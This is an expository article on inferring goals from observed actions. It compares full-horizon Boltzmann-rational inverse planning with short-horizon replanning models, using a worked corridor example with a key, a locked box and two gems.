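# Inferring the goals of people who plan a few steps ahead

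## What it takes to infer a goal from actions

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. People do it when they guess why a friend has got up from the couch and walked to the kitchen. Programs do it too, and computer scientists usually call the task goal recognition or plan recognition. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) describes it as "planning in reverse", because the observer sees some of a planner's actions and looks for the goal the planner started from. Psychologists call it inverse planning, the name that *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives to a theory of how people understand one another. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, is more general. It estimates a reward function, a numerical description of what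 an agent wants, of which a single goal is the simplest case.

In this section, the observer is the person or program that infers a goal, and the agent is whoever acts. An observer who knows the agent's goal can predict what the agent will do next, and *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) adds that two agents can then coordinate without talking. Goal inference also matters to engineers who want people to grasp a robot's goal early, because the robot's planner has to estimate what an observer would conclude from each possible plan (*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, 2026). Inferring goals also makes it possible to help. Infants of 18 months offer help to adults they have just watched try something and fail, a finding that *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational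 Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) takes as its starting point. These infants have inferred a goal from actions that did not reach it. An observer therefore needs some idea of how people go wrong when they pursue a goal, and researchers disagree about what that idea should be.

### Candidate goals, a prior and Bayes' rule

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) states the problem in its standard form. The observer has a description of the world and of what each action does, a starting situation, the sequence of actions seen so far, and a finite list of candidate goals, one of which is the true goal. The observer must rank the candidates or, better, give each a probability.

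The finite list of possible goals is a convenience. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), people watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word that the stack would spell. The nine to eleven blocks could spell between 150 and 800 English words, and a kitchen or an office offers far more possible goals than that. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues propose that people use partial results to think of a few candidates (a boiled kettle suggests tea) and then check each one against the actions. The checking is the part that matters here, and it works the same way for two candidates as for 800.

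Before the agent moves, the observer gives each candidate goal a starting probability, called the prior. Ramírez and Geffner gave all goals the same prior in their experiments. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) makes the prior inversely proportional to the cost of the shortest plan, so a goal with twice the cost of another gets half the prior. For the word game, the 2024 team based the prior on how often words occur in English, but reduced the differences between words because the raw frequencies fitted people's guesses badly.

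The observer also needs, for each candidate, the probability that an agent with that goal would have done what this agent did. Statisticians call it the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a goal after the observer has seen the actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the posterior, the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

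In the kitchen example, with made-up numbers, tea and a snack start at 50 percent each. The friend opens the fridge, which has probability 0.9 if the goal is a snack and 0.3 if it is tea, since the friend may want milk. Multiplying each goal's starting probability by these numbers gives 0.45 for the snack and 0.15 for tea, so the snack rises to 75 percent. Then the friend fills the kettle. If that has probability 0.1 for the snack and 0.8 for tea, the observer multiplies the earlier products by these numbers and gets 0.045 and 0.12. Tea now leads with about 73 percent. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) describes a program that does this by keeping one weight per goal and multiplying it by the probability of each new action as it arrives.

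Multiplying the probabilities of the actions is valid only if each probability depends on the goal, the present situation, and nothing else that the observer leaves out. This condition fails when someone is still carrying out a plan from three steps ago, because their actions also depend on that plan. To allow for such people, an observer has to keep track of possible plans as well as possible goals.

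### Why the likelihood needs a model of planning

The kitchen example gave no source for its likelihoods, but a real observer needs one. Baker and colleagues distinguish two older sources. Some programs had the likelihoods in advance, along with a stock of the plans that people follow for each goal, while others estimated them from a large record of past behaviour. Neither source is much use in a maze that nobody has walked before. The alternative is to assume that people tend to choose efficient means to their ends. The observer can then do the agent's planning, working out what someone with a given goal would do in the new maze.

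In planning, a state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as where the agent stands and what it carries. An action turns one state into another and has a cost. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues drew, a step up, down or sideways had a cost of 1, and a diagonal step had a cost of √2. Standing still also had a cost of 1, so waiting raised the total. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal, and an optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost. A policy specifies what to do in every state the agent might be in, either as a single action or as a probability for each action. Observers need something like a policy because the people they watch stray from any single plan.

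To calculate the likelihood of a goal, the observer assumes the agent has that goal, plans from the agent's position, and checks how probable the observed actions would then be. The observer repeats this for each candidate goal. Ramírez and Geffner's program runs a planner twice per goal, once to find the optimal plan that includes the observed actions and once to find the optimal plan that does not, so it solves 40 planning problems for 20 candidate goals. The better the first plan is relative to the second, the better the goal explains the observed actions.

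Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with an example called the Noisy Walk. An agent starts at the bottom of an 11-by-11 grid and heads for one of six marked cells, A to F. It ends at E but doesn't take a shortest path. After six steps, the observed route is about 3.2 units longer than the best alternative for an agent going to A, but only about 0.8 longer for one going to C, so C is the more likely goal of the two at that point. The most likely goals are A, B and C up to step 3, C and D after step 7, and E alone after step 11. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method assumed that agents plan optimally. It accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained the observed actions, so it would have rejected all six goals, including E.

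The actions an agent doesn't take are also evidence about its goal. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants a dot moving around a wall in a maze with three possible goals marked. In one version the wall was solid, and in another it had a gap that was a shortcut to goal B. The dot took the same path in both, but participants thought B was less likely when there was a gap, presumably because an agent heading for B would have used it. In the word game, suppose someone puts an *i* on top of *nk*, which suggests "pink", and then puts a *t* on the loose *p*. The letters still fit "pink", but nobody trying to spell it would cover the *p*, the block they needed next.

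One family of programs avoids planning afresh at each observation by using landmarks, the intermediate results that any plan for a goal must produce. These programs count how many of each goal's landmarks the agent has already reached, which takes little computation. Finding the landmarks is, in the worst case, as hard as planning, but programs can use an approximate set and need to find it only once per problem, before observations begin.

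It is also unclear how well such a program works when agents take unfamiliar routes to their goals. Abdelwahed and colleagues generated five different plans for each goal in a standard test set, hid some of the actions, and ran a leading landmark program on the rest. With a tenth of the actions visible, its precision (the share of the goals it selected that were correct) averaged 57 percent if it had to succeed on at least one of the five versions, and 13 percent if it had to succeed on all five. With every action visible, the figures were 95 and 93 percent. Even among complete plans, then, the route made a large difference when few actions were visible. The experiment did not test short-sighted agents, because all five plans came from a planner that searches the whole way to the goal.

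### A corridor with two gems

A very small example is enough to show where the disagreement lies. A corridor consists of cells in a row:

| −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | | | agent | | | | locked box, red gem inside | yellow gem |

The box does not block the way, and the yellow gem lies in the open. The agent can step one cell left or right. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and picking things up or opening the box carries none. The agent and the observer both see the whole corridor and know that the key opens the box. The agent wants one of the two gems, and at the start the observer has no reason to think either is the more likely goal.

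The agent walks four steps right, to the box. There it turns, and walks seven steps left, to the key.

What should the observer believe after the agent's first step to the right? Someone who wants the yellow gem would obviously take that step. Someone who wants the red gem needs the key first, and the key is on the left, so for them the step is a waste, although it brings them closer to the red gem. Should the observer think red less likely after each of the four steps to the right, and by how much? At the box, the agent is one step from the yellow gem and turns away from it. That may be enough to conclude that it wants the red gem. Or an observer who has counted four steps against red may need to see several steps to the left before favouring it. How sure should the observer be once the agent reaches the key?

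Baker and colleagues open their paper with a similar case, in which a woman walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. They offer three explanations: she is behaving erratically on the way to her destination, she has changed her mind, or she has finished an errand that nobody noticed. A version of each could explain what the agent does in the corridor. The agent may also have wanted the red gem all along, gone straight for it, and thought about the key only when it reached the lock. The closest published example is the puzzle Doors, Keys & Gems, in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) had an agent double back for a key that it needed for a second door.

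### How far ahead the simulated planner should look

Whether an observer can use the fourth explanation depends on the planning horizon, the number of steps ahead that a planner considers before acting. From cell 0, the shortest way to the red gem takes 10 steps, three to the key and seven to the box. An agent that looks ten steps ahead can find this route. An agent that looks two steps ahead sees neither the key nor the box, so it needs a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to tell promising cells from poor ones. The obvious heuristic in a corridor is the number of cells between the agent and the gem, ignoring locks. By that measure, moving four steps right reduces the distance to the red gem from 4 to 0, but it actually increases the number of steps needed from 10 to 14.

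In one approach, the observer simulates a full-horizon planner, an agent who evaluates actions by their consequences all the way to the goal. This approach treats people's mistakes as noise, usually by assuming that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it makes worse errors less often. In the other approach, the observer simulates a short-horizon replanner, who searches a limited way ahead, carries out the partial plan and then plans again. If the agent wants the red gem, the first four steps right are all mistakes for a full-horizon planner, but they can all be sensible for a short-horizon replanner. Both approaches use Bayes' rule and can start from the same prior. They differ only in the likelihood, which is how probable the observed actions are given each possible goal.

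The full-horizon model is the established one. The NIPE paper uses it and acknowledges that it makes no allowance for limited thinking, but defends it as a widely used choice that can handle unsystematic errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) argue that many errors are systematic, because they come from the difficulty of planning itself. They also object that the model puts a "cognitively implausible burden" on the observer, who must find the best route to every candidate goal before interpreting a single action. In the corridor, this only requires adding up a few steps for two gems, but it could be infeasible with hundreds of candidates and long plans.

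Evidence about how far ahead people plan helps determine which model can be used to infer their goals correctly. Finding out which model describes human observers requires separate experiments, because people might look three steps ahead themselves and still interpret others as though they had thought everything through. An observer with little time may also prefer to simulate a short-sighted planner, which takes less computation, even when the agent plans further ahead.

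An observer cannot always tell a short horizon from a different goal. (A short horizon limits how far ahead someone thinks, which is different from caring less about what comes later.) The first four steps in the corridor fit both a far-sighted agent who wants the yellow gem and a short-sighted agent who wants the red one. The turn at the box helps to separate them. But if the short-sighted agent reaches the box, finds that it has no key, and settles for the yellow gem one step further on, its whole path is identical to that of an agent who wanted only the yellow gem all along.

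## The full-horizon view: people as nearly optimal planners

The case for simulating a full-horizon planner begins with animation studies of infants by the developmental psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues. They found that babies between six and twelve months old treat even simple two-dimensional shapes as if they had goals. Baker and colleagues, who build on these studies, report that the babies expected a shape to keep using the most efficient means to its goal when its surroundings changed. For example, a shape that has been going round a wall to reach something should go straight there once the wall is gone. Given any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal, babies could also work out the third.

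Gergely and his colleagues argued that an infant can do this without any notion of beliefs or desires, just by assuming that actions are efficient ways to reach goals. Adults do think about beliefs, but they still seem to assume that actions are efficient. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we expect people to choose the actions that best achieve their desires, given what they believe. *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) expresses this expectation as a probabilistic model, which accounted qualitatively for several of the infants' inferences and quantitatively for adults' predictions.

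The efficiency principle, taken strictly, cannot serve as a likelihood, because it would assign zero probability to any detour. The observer also needs a rule for how often people fall short of the best action, and by how much.

### Values and the Boltzmann rule

The value of an action is minus the total cost of taking it and then following the best route to the goal. In the corridor, an agent at cell 0 that wants the yellow gem has a value of −5 for stepping right. Stepping left has a value of −7, because the agent would have to walk back over the same cell. The Boltzmann rule turns these values into probabilities:

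P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and β sets how reliable the agent is. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the agent takes the best action more consistently. For a given β, the probabilities depend only on the differences between the actions' values. With β = 1, an action whose value is 2 lower than the best one's is exp(−2), or 0.135, times as likely, and an action whose value is 4 lower is only 0.018 times as likely. An agent with just two actions whose values differ by 2 therefore picks the worse one with probability 0.12.

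The observer has to compute the values first. Baker and colleagues use dynamic programming, whose textbook form is value iteration. Value iteration starts every state at 0 and then repeatedly updates all the states. For each action available in a state, it subtracts the action's cost from the current value of the state the action leads to. The highest result becomes the state's new value, while the goal's value stays at 0.

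With the yellow gem as the goal, the first sweep sets every cell in the corridor except the gem's to −1. This is the correct value for the cell next to the gem, so the second sweep keeps it at −1 and lowers the rest to −2. The correct values spread outwards until, after eight sweeps, the cell with the key reaches −8 and the values stop changing. For the red gem, a state must record both the agent's position and whether it holds the key, which doubles the number of states. The program finishes these calculations for both gems before it interprets the agent's first step. By then, the value of stepping right from cell 0 reflects the lock four cells ahead and the key three cells behind.

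### What the rule gives for the corridor

Suppose β is 1 and each gem has a prior of 0.5. If the agent wants the yellow gem, a step left anywhere in the corridor adds 2 steps to its route. If it wants the red gem and has no key, a step right adds 2 steps, because the key is to the left. A step right therefore has probability 0.88 if the goal is yellow and 0.12 if it is red, and for a step left the two probabilities swap. Each step multiplies the odds by about 7.4 in favor of the gem that makes the step more likely.

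| Where the agent is | Yellow gem | Red gem |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One step right | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| At the box, after four steps right | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| One step back from the box | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| Back at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At the key | 0.0025 | 0.9975 |

By this calculation, the observer should count every step to the right as evidence against the red gem and be almost certain that the goal is the yellow one when the agent reaches the box. The first step back to the left hardly changes that, because it has the same weight as any other step left, even though the agent is leaving a yellow gem that is only one cell away. Four steps left exactly cancel four steps right for any β, so when the agent returns to cell 0, the observer knows no more about the goal than at the start. At the key, red has the same probability as if the agent had walked straight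 there.

If the agent wanted the red gem all along, the observer is right in the end but favours the wrong gem for seven of the eleven steps. A lower β makes the observer more cautious but doesn't change this pattern. With β = 0.5, the probability of yellow reaches 0.98 at the box, and the probability of red reaches 0.95 at the key.

### How well the model matches people's judgements

The maze study with the gap in the wall was the first of three experiments by Baker and colleagues. It used 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. The researchers told viewers that the dot was an intelligent alien. Each animation paused before the alien reached a goal, and viewers picked the most likely of three goals and rated the other two against it.

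In a second experiment, 16 people saw a whole path and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched between one and four routes to a goal and judged which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place.

Baker and colleagues compared the answers with four versions of their model. All four use the Boltzmann rule but make different assumptions about goals. The table gives the correlation between each version and people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

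| Assumption about the goal | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The agent may visit a subgoal first | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best figures are very high, but they come from versions other than the one in the corridor calculation. That version assumes one fixed goal, so it can only count a detour as noise, and it did worst or joint worst in every experiment. In the first experiment it needed a β of 0.5 to fit people's answers at all well, while the other versions fitted best with a β of 2 or more. An observer who can explain a detour by a change of goal or an errand has less to count as noise.

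In some of the animations, the alien makes a turn like the one in the corridor. It walks around the wall instead of through the gap, which suggests that its goal is A rather than B, and then turns towards B. Viewers switched to B immediately, and so did the version with changing goals, but the fixed-goal version still favoured A.

The same assumption helps in the corridor. Suppose the observer assumes a one in ten chance, before each step, that the agent switches to the other gem. With β = 1, the observer gives red a probability of 0.02 when the agent reaches the box, 0.49 one step later and 0.88 after two steps. This observer recovers much faster, but believes that the agent wanted the yellow gem and changed its mind.

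The third experiment shows when people explain a bent route as an errand rather than a change of mind. When several routes from different starting points all bent through the same square, people expected the next route to do so too. They were more confident when the bend took the alien further out of its way. Baker and colleagues also worked out which assumption best explained the animations themselves, without using people's answers. In each experiment, that assumption also matched people's answers best, so people seem to adjust their idea of a goal to the behaviour they see.

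The version that uses only the latest move scored 0.96 in the first experiment, close to the best score, because the models made similar predictions for most of the animations. The difference came mainly from a small set in which the latest move pointed equally to A and B but the earlier path did not. Viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B in this set, which they could only do by weighing the whole path. More importantly for the choice of horizon, none of the four versions simulated a planner with limited foresight. The experiments therefore show that full-horizon values are good enough to predict people's judgements in these mazes, but not whether a short horizon would have done as well.

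### Using ordinary planners in reverse

Value iteration visits every state, and a problem with many movable objects can have too many states for this to be practical. Ordinary planning programs avoid this by searching for one plan from one starting point. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) showed how to infer goals with such programs. They add a marker to the planning problem for each observed action, which becomes true only when the agent performs that action after the earlier observed ones. Finding a plan that reaches the goal and contains the observed actions in order is then a normal planning problem with a few extra goals.

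Their 2009 method rules out a goal if no optimal plan for it contains all the observed actions. Suppose six lettered blocks stand in a tower, and the possible goals are the words "year", "yeast" and "tray". The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E, and later pick up T again. Picking up T again is unnecessary for "year", which has no T, and for "yeast", where T is the bottom block and could have stayed on the table. Only "tray" has a shortest plan that contains all three actions, so it is the only goal the method keeps.

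The 2010 version by Ramírez and Geffner turns the costs of the best plan with the observed actions and the best plan without them into a probability. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is:

P(actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to a choice between two whole plans. The likelihood is 0.5 if the two plans are equally good, and 1 if every plan for the goal includes the observed actions.

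The formula counts only one lowest-cost plan that fits the observations and one that doesn't. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a goal with four plans of equal cost, only one of which fits the observations. The likelihood should be one in four, but the formula gives one in two. They argue that this matters little when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and there is a single lowest-cost plan of each kind.

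The method also allows for actions that the observer missed, which helps when observations are patchy but can discard information. After the agent's four steps right in the corridor, both gems would have a likelihood of 1, because any route to either gem includes those four steps, even if a trip to the key comes first. An observer who knows that nothing came before those steps can instead compare plans that begin with them to plans that don't. For the yellow gem, the best plan of the first kind costs 5 and the best of the second kind costs 7. For the red gem, the costs are 18 and 10. With β = 1, yellow then has a probability of 0.9996, almost exactly what the step-by-step calculation gave.

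Tests show how much the method depends on accurate costs. In a block-stacking task with 20 possible words, Ramírez and Geffner hid some of the agent's actions and used the method to rank the words by likelihood. With a planner that finds optimal plans, the true word always ranked first or tied for first. An average of six words shared first place when a tenth of the actions were visible, and 1.27 when 70 percent were visible. With a faster planner that stops at the first plan it finds, the true word was in first place only 73 percent of the time, even when every action was visible. The agents in this task followed optimal plans, which suited the method's assumption. In two smaller tasks, involving campus movements and kitchen activities, the agents' plans were not optimal, but the method with the optimal planner still ranked the true goal first in at least 88 percent of cases.

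### Why researchers still use it

Once the costs and possible goals are specified, an observer using the full-horizon model has only one number to set, β. A model of short-sighted planning also needs a search budget, a heuristic and some account of how the search proceeds, and the observer can be wrong about each of them. The full-horizon model's simplicity is an advantage, but β is not a fixed property of people. Baker and colleagues' best-fitting values ranged from 0.5 in the hindsight experiment to 5 in the experiment on future routes.

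The model also describes only which actions people are likely to take, not the thinking behind them. Its description is the same for two people who arrive at the same sensible route through quite different thoughts. Baker and colleagues leave open whether observers hold a theory that others act rationally or use their own planning process to simulate another person's, and their model is consistent with both accounts.

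In easy tasks, the assumption of near-optimal planning may be true. Baker and colleagues suggest that people evolved to be good at finding their way around in two dimensions and at understanding others who are doing so. For tasks where people plan less well, Baker and colleagues call a noisy rational agent "a reasonable first approximation" for an observer, just as everyday ideas about falling objects are useful but simpler than physics. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) favours the short-horizon view but provides some support for this approximation. When an agent in a maze took a few false steps and corrected itself, models whose only source of error was noisy actions matched people's judgements slightly better than the short-horizon model did.

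Researchers have also found the approach easy to extend. Ullman, Baker and colleagues used it in *Help or Hinder* (2009) to infer whether one agent is helping or obstructing another. Ramírez and Geffner adapted their planning method in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* to agents who cannot see everything and whose actions have uncertain results. The NIPE paper (2023) applied inverse planning to written stories about a game show, using a language model to turn each story into a planning problem.

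*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a treasure-hunt game. Players needed an amulet that one of several wizards was carrying. They could search for it themselves, or pay less per move to watch another player who knew where it was. The paper's model infers the other player's goal by applying the Boltzmann rule to the cost of the best complete plan, then works out how long watching is worth the price. Its predictions of how many steps people would watch correlated with the actual numbers at 0.83, about as well as one half of the participants predicted the other half (0.80). People watched slightly longer than predicted, which Ying and colleagues think may be because participants allowed for the other player's latest move being a mistake.

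In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses the Boltzmann rule to learn household tasks from one to three demonstrations. It applies the rule both to the choice of plan and to the movements that carry out the plan. Computing the exact likelihood would require solving too many long planning problems, so the method uses a substitute that takes less computation. After one demonstration, the robot's success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems without this kind of inference; after three, it was 28 points higher. Those systems also lacked feedback from a planner, so the Boltzmann rule can account for only part of the improvement.

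### Errors that are hard to see

Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an error depends on how much worse it makes the expected outcome, not on how hard it is to notice. Alanqary and colleagues object that the rule therefore covers only small slips in action and misses mistakes in the plan itself. They compare someone who takes one step out of the house before turning back for their keys with someone who turns back only at the bus stop. One step could be a slip, but walking to the bus stop suggests that the plan left out the keys.

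Suppose the agent in the corridor wants the red gem and the key is right beside the agent, at cell −1. A first step to the right would add 2 steps to the trip, and its probability under the full-horizon model would be 0.12. Both numbers would be the same if the key were 100 cells to the left. Yet people would presumably overlook the distant key far more often, since they would have to think much further ahead to see that they should start by walking away from the gem.

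The rule also treats the four steps to the box as four separate errors, each with a probability of 0.12, so all four together have a probability of about 0.0002. But someone who hasn't thought about the key is making a single error, and after the first step the other three are to be expected.

Lowering β makes the walk to the box more plausible, but it also makes mistakes more likely on easy choices, because the same β applies to easy and hard choices. At β = 0.25, the four steps still have a probability of only 0.02, and an agent standing next to an unlocked gem that it wants would step away from it 38 percent of the time.

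## The short-horizon view: people search a little, act and replan

The walk to the box makes more sense if the agent set off before it had finished planning, as a short-horizon replanner routinely does. Such a planner makes mistakes mainly because it stops searching too early, so an observer who simulates it expects more mistakes on harder problems.

### Where the idea comes from

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that theories of choice assumed people have far more knowledge and computing power than they do. He described a person who looks at options one at a time and takes one that is good enough. The paper started research on bounded rationality, the study of how people choose sensibly when they cannot think everything through.

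In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that most plans are partial. Someone decides to visit a friend on Saturday and chooses the train later. They also stick to the decision unless something gives them a reason to reconsider it, because constantly reconsidering everything would defeat the purpose of planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) cite Bratman for the partial plans in their model.

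In *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (1990), the computer scientist Richard Korf adapted the limited search used in chess programs to problems with a single agent. Chess programs cannot search to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and commit to a move. Korf's programs also look a limited way ahead, use a heuristic to evaluate the states they reach, make one move, and search again. If the estimates never changed, a program could keep returning to the same dead end, so Korf's programs store a corrected estimate for each state they leave. This makes the dead end look worse on every visit.

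### The 2020 model, step by step

The agent that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled in 2020 starts each step by checking its plan. If the plan covers the current state, the agent carries out the next action without further planning. If the plan has run out or does not include the current state, the agent searches again and adds the result to the end of the plan.

At the start of each new search, the agent randomly draws a search budget, the largest number of states it will examine, from a negative binomial distribution. The budget can be thought of as a measure of patience. After each state, the agent carries on with probability q and loses patience with probability 1 − q, and it stops when it has lost patience r times. The average budget is r × q / (1 − q). Most of the experiments use r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives an average of 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38 states.

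Budgets vary a lot around this average. The most likely budgets are 18 and 19 states, about 10 percent of searches stop before the tenth state, and about 3 percent go beyond 100. If r were 1, the most likely budget would be zero states. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a higher r because extremely short plans are unhelpful and extremely long ones take too much effort. The average of 38 comes from values of r and q that the researchers chose, not from measurements of people's planning. They used the same values to generate the imperfect plans on which they tested their observer.

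The search itself is a noisy version of A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard planning algorithm. A* gives each state s a score for the goal g:

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to the state, and h(s, g) is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from there to the goal. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score next. The noisy version chooses at random, with probabilities that favour low scores:

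P(expand s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

Expanding a state means examining it and adding the states one action away to the list of candidates. The number γ controls the noise, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly set it to 0.1. At that setting, a state is only about 1/22,000 as likely to be expanded next as one whose score is 1 lower. When every step costs 1, noise this low mostly just breaks ties.

When the budget runs out, the search returns the path to the state it selected last. The agent follows this partial plan to its end and then draws a new budget. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' illustrated example, the first search yields two actions, the agent carries them out, and a second search at step 3 adds three more.

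The agent in this model follows its plan exactly, and only the length and order of its search are random. An observer who saw everything accurately would therefore have to rule out a goal as soon as the agent departed from every plan the observer had imagined for that goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the observer sees positions and objects slightly inaccurately, so a small mismatch counts against a plan without eliminating it.

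### A search in the corridor

Suppose the agent wants the red gem, uses the heuristic that ignores locks, and picks up the key on reaching cell −3. Its search from cell 0 then goes as follows.

| States examined | Situation | Steps so far | Estimated steps left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | Cells 0 to +4, no key | 0 to 4 | 4 to 0 | 4 |
| 6th and 7th | Cells −1 and +5, no key | 1 and 5 | 5 and 1 | 6 |
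| 8th | Cell −2, no key | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 9th | Cell −3, with the key | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 10th to 16th | Cells −2 to +4, with the key | 4 to 10 | 6 to 0 | 10 |

A search that stops within the first five states produces a plan to walk right, towards the box. Only a search of 16 states finds the whole route. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, about 4 percent of searches stop within five states and 79 percent reach the sixteenth. The others end in between and sometimes produce odd plans. For example, if the sixth state is cell +5 and the budget ends there, an agent that wants the red gem plans to walk past it to the yellow one. This happens because the search returns the last state selected, and it probably doesn't reflect how people think.

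A budget of 38 states is therefore more than enough for this corridor, but not for a much longer one. If every distance were ten times as long, the search would have to examine 41 states to reach the box, and 64 percent of searches would stop by then.

The model also resolves the objection about keys that are hard to think of. Under the Boltzmann rule, the distance to the key didn't affect the chance of a first step to the right, but it strongly affects the noisy A* search. With the key at cell −1, the search needs about 12 states to find the whole route, and 86 percent of searches get that far. With the key at cell −100, it needs about 210, and only about one search in 4,000 gets that far.

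How many steps ahead an agent can plan with a budget of 38 states depends on how well its heuristic guides the search. The plan can be almost 38 steps long if the heuristic points the right way, but a misleading heuristic may make the agent use up the whole budget searching around an obstacle next to where it started.

### What the planner assumes beyond its horizon

A planner that stops searching early needs a value for each state where it might stop, so that it can compare them. The simplest choice is zero. *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) uses a planner that adds up the rewards it can collect in the next few steps, ignores anything further away, takes one action, and then looks the same number of steps ahead again. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Owain Evans and Noah Goodman also gave no reward to states beyond the horizon in a 2015 paper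 on the preferences of bounded agents.

This works if there are rewards along the way, but it fails when the only reward is a distant goal. Suppose the agent in the corridor wants the yellow gem and looks four steps ahead. From cell 0, every four-step path incurs the same penalty of 4 and none reaches the gem, so the agent picks one at random. If it happens to reach cell +1, the gem is within four steps and the agent walks straight to it.

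The problem is worse for the red gem. The key is three steps away, but picking it up earns no reward, so an agent with a horizon of four has no reason to fetch it. The agent needs to look ten steps ahead before left seems better than right. With a shorter horizon it moves at random, so the 11-step walk to the box and back to the key has a probability of 1 in 2,048. An observer using this model would see four steps straight towards the red gem as aimless.

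MacGlashan and Littman acknowledge that such a planner behaves randomly until the goal is within its horizon. Their program can avoid this problem because it infers a whole reward function, which may include small rewards along the route to the goal. They tested it on a 30-by-30 grid, using demonstrations by an expert who received 1 for blue cells, −10 for three kinds of obstacle and 0 for everything else. With a horizon of six steps, the program learned a reward that rose gradually towards the goal, much as the expert's value function did. Such a reward is adequate for copying the expert, but it is harder to use for identifying the goal because it mixes what the expert wanted with how to get there.

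Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead use a heuristic to estimate the distance remaining beyond the horizon. In their mazes, it is the number of cells across plus the number up or down to the goal, ignoring walls and doors. This gives even a very short search a direction, but it also produces mistakes that follow a pattern. In one of their puzzles, an agent that wants a blue gem has a single key and ignores two more at the bottom of the maze. It uses its key on the first door in front of the gem and then gets stuck. A short search makes this mistake easily because the far side of the door is closer to the gem.

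After such a failure, a full-horizon model can learn nothing more about what the agent wanted, because every action is equally useless once the goal is out of reach. The full-horizon observer that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for comparison stopped updating its probabilities at the door, where it wrongly rated the red gem the most likely goal. Their short-horizon observer had already inferred that the goal was the blue gem when the agent turned towards the door, and its inference did not change.

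A planner can also learn from experience what to expect beyond its horizon. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied people who crossed a simulated road or overtook cars on a simulated highway. Its method trains several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead: 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for the road crossing. Each planner adds up the rewards within its horizon and estimates the rest from its own practice runs. The method also infers which distances best explain a person's actions in each situation. The design draws on a 2016 model by Mehdi Keramati and colleagues, in which people plan a few steps and judge the rest by past outcomes.

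This method predicted 65 percent of actions in the crossing task and 72 percent on the highway, compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard full-horizon method. A planner with one fixed horizon predicted 61 and 65 percent, so much of the improvement came from letting the horizon vary. But a program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward predicted 69 and 79 percent, so good predictions are weak evidence that the participants planned in this way.

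Kim and colleagues also note that if the learned estimate were exactly right, the length of the horizon would make no difference on average. In the corridor, for example, an agent that already knows that the red gem is 9 steps from cell −1 and 11 steps from cell +1 only has to look one step ahead. A short horizon causes errors only when the estimate at its edge is wrong. Someone can therefore seem short-sighted in an unfamiliar building and far-sighted at home, although they think equally far ahead in both. The observer has to model both the person's estimates and their horizon correctly.

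### Myopia, noise and discounting

Myopia means missing a consequence because it lies beyond the planning horizon. It is easy to confuse with random slips and with discounting, which means giving later rewards less weight. MacGlashan and Littman's planner has a separate parameter for each of the three, so each can vary independently.

An agent that steps the wrong way by accident will probably turn back at the next step, while a myopic agent keeps going until it is close enough to notice the problem. In the corridor, the agent turns exactly where a myopic agent would, at the lock.

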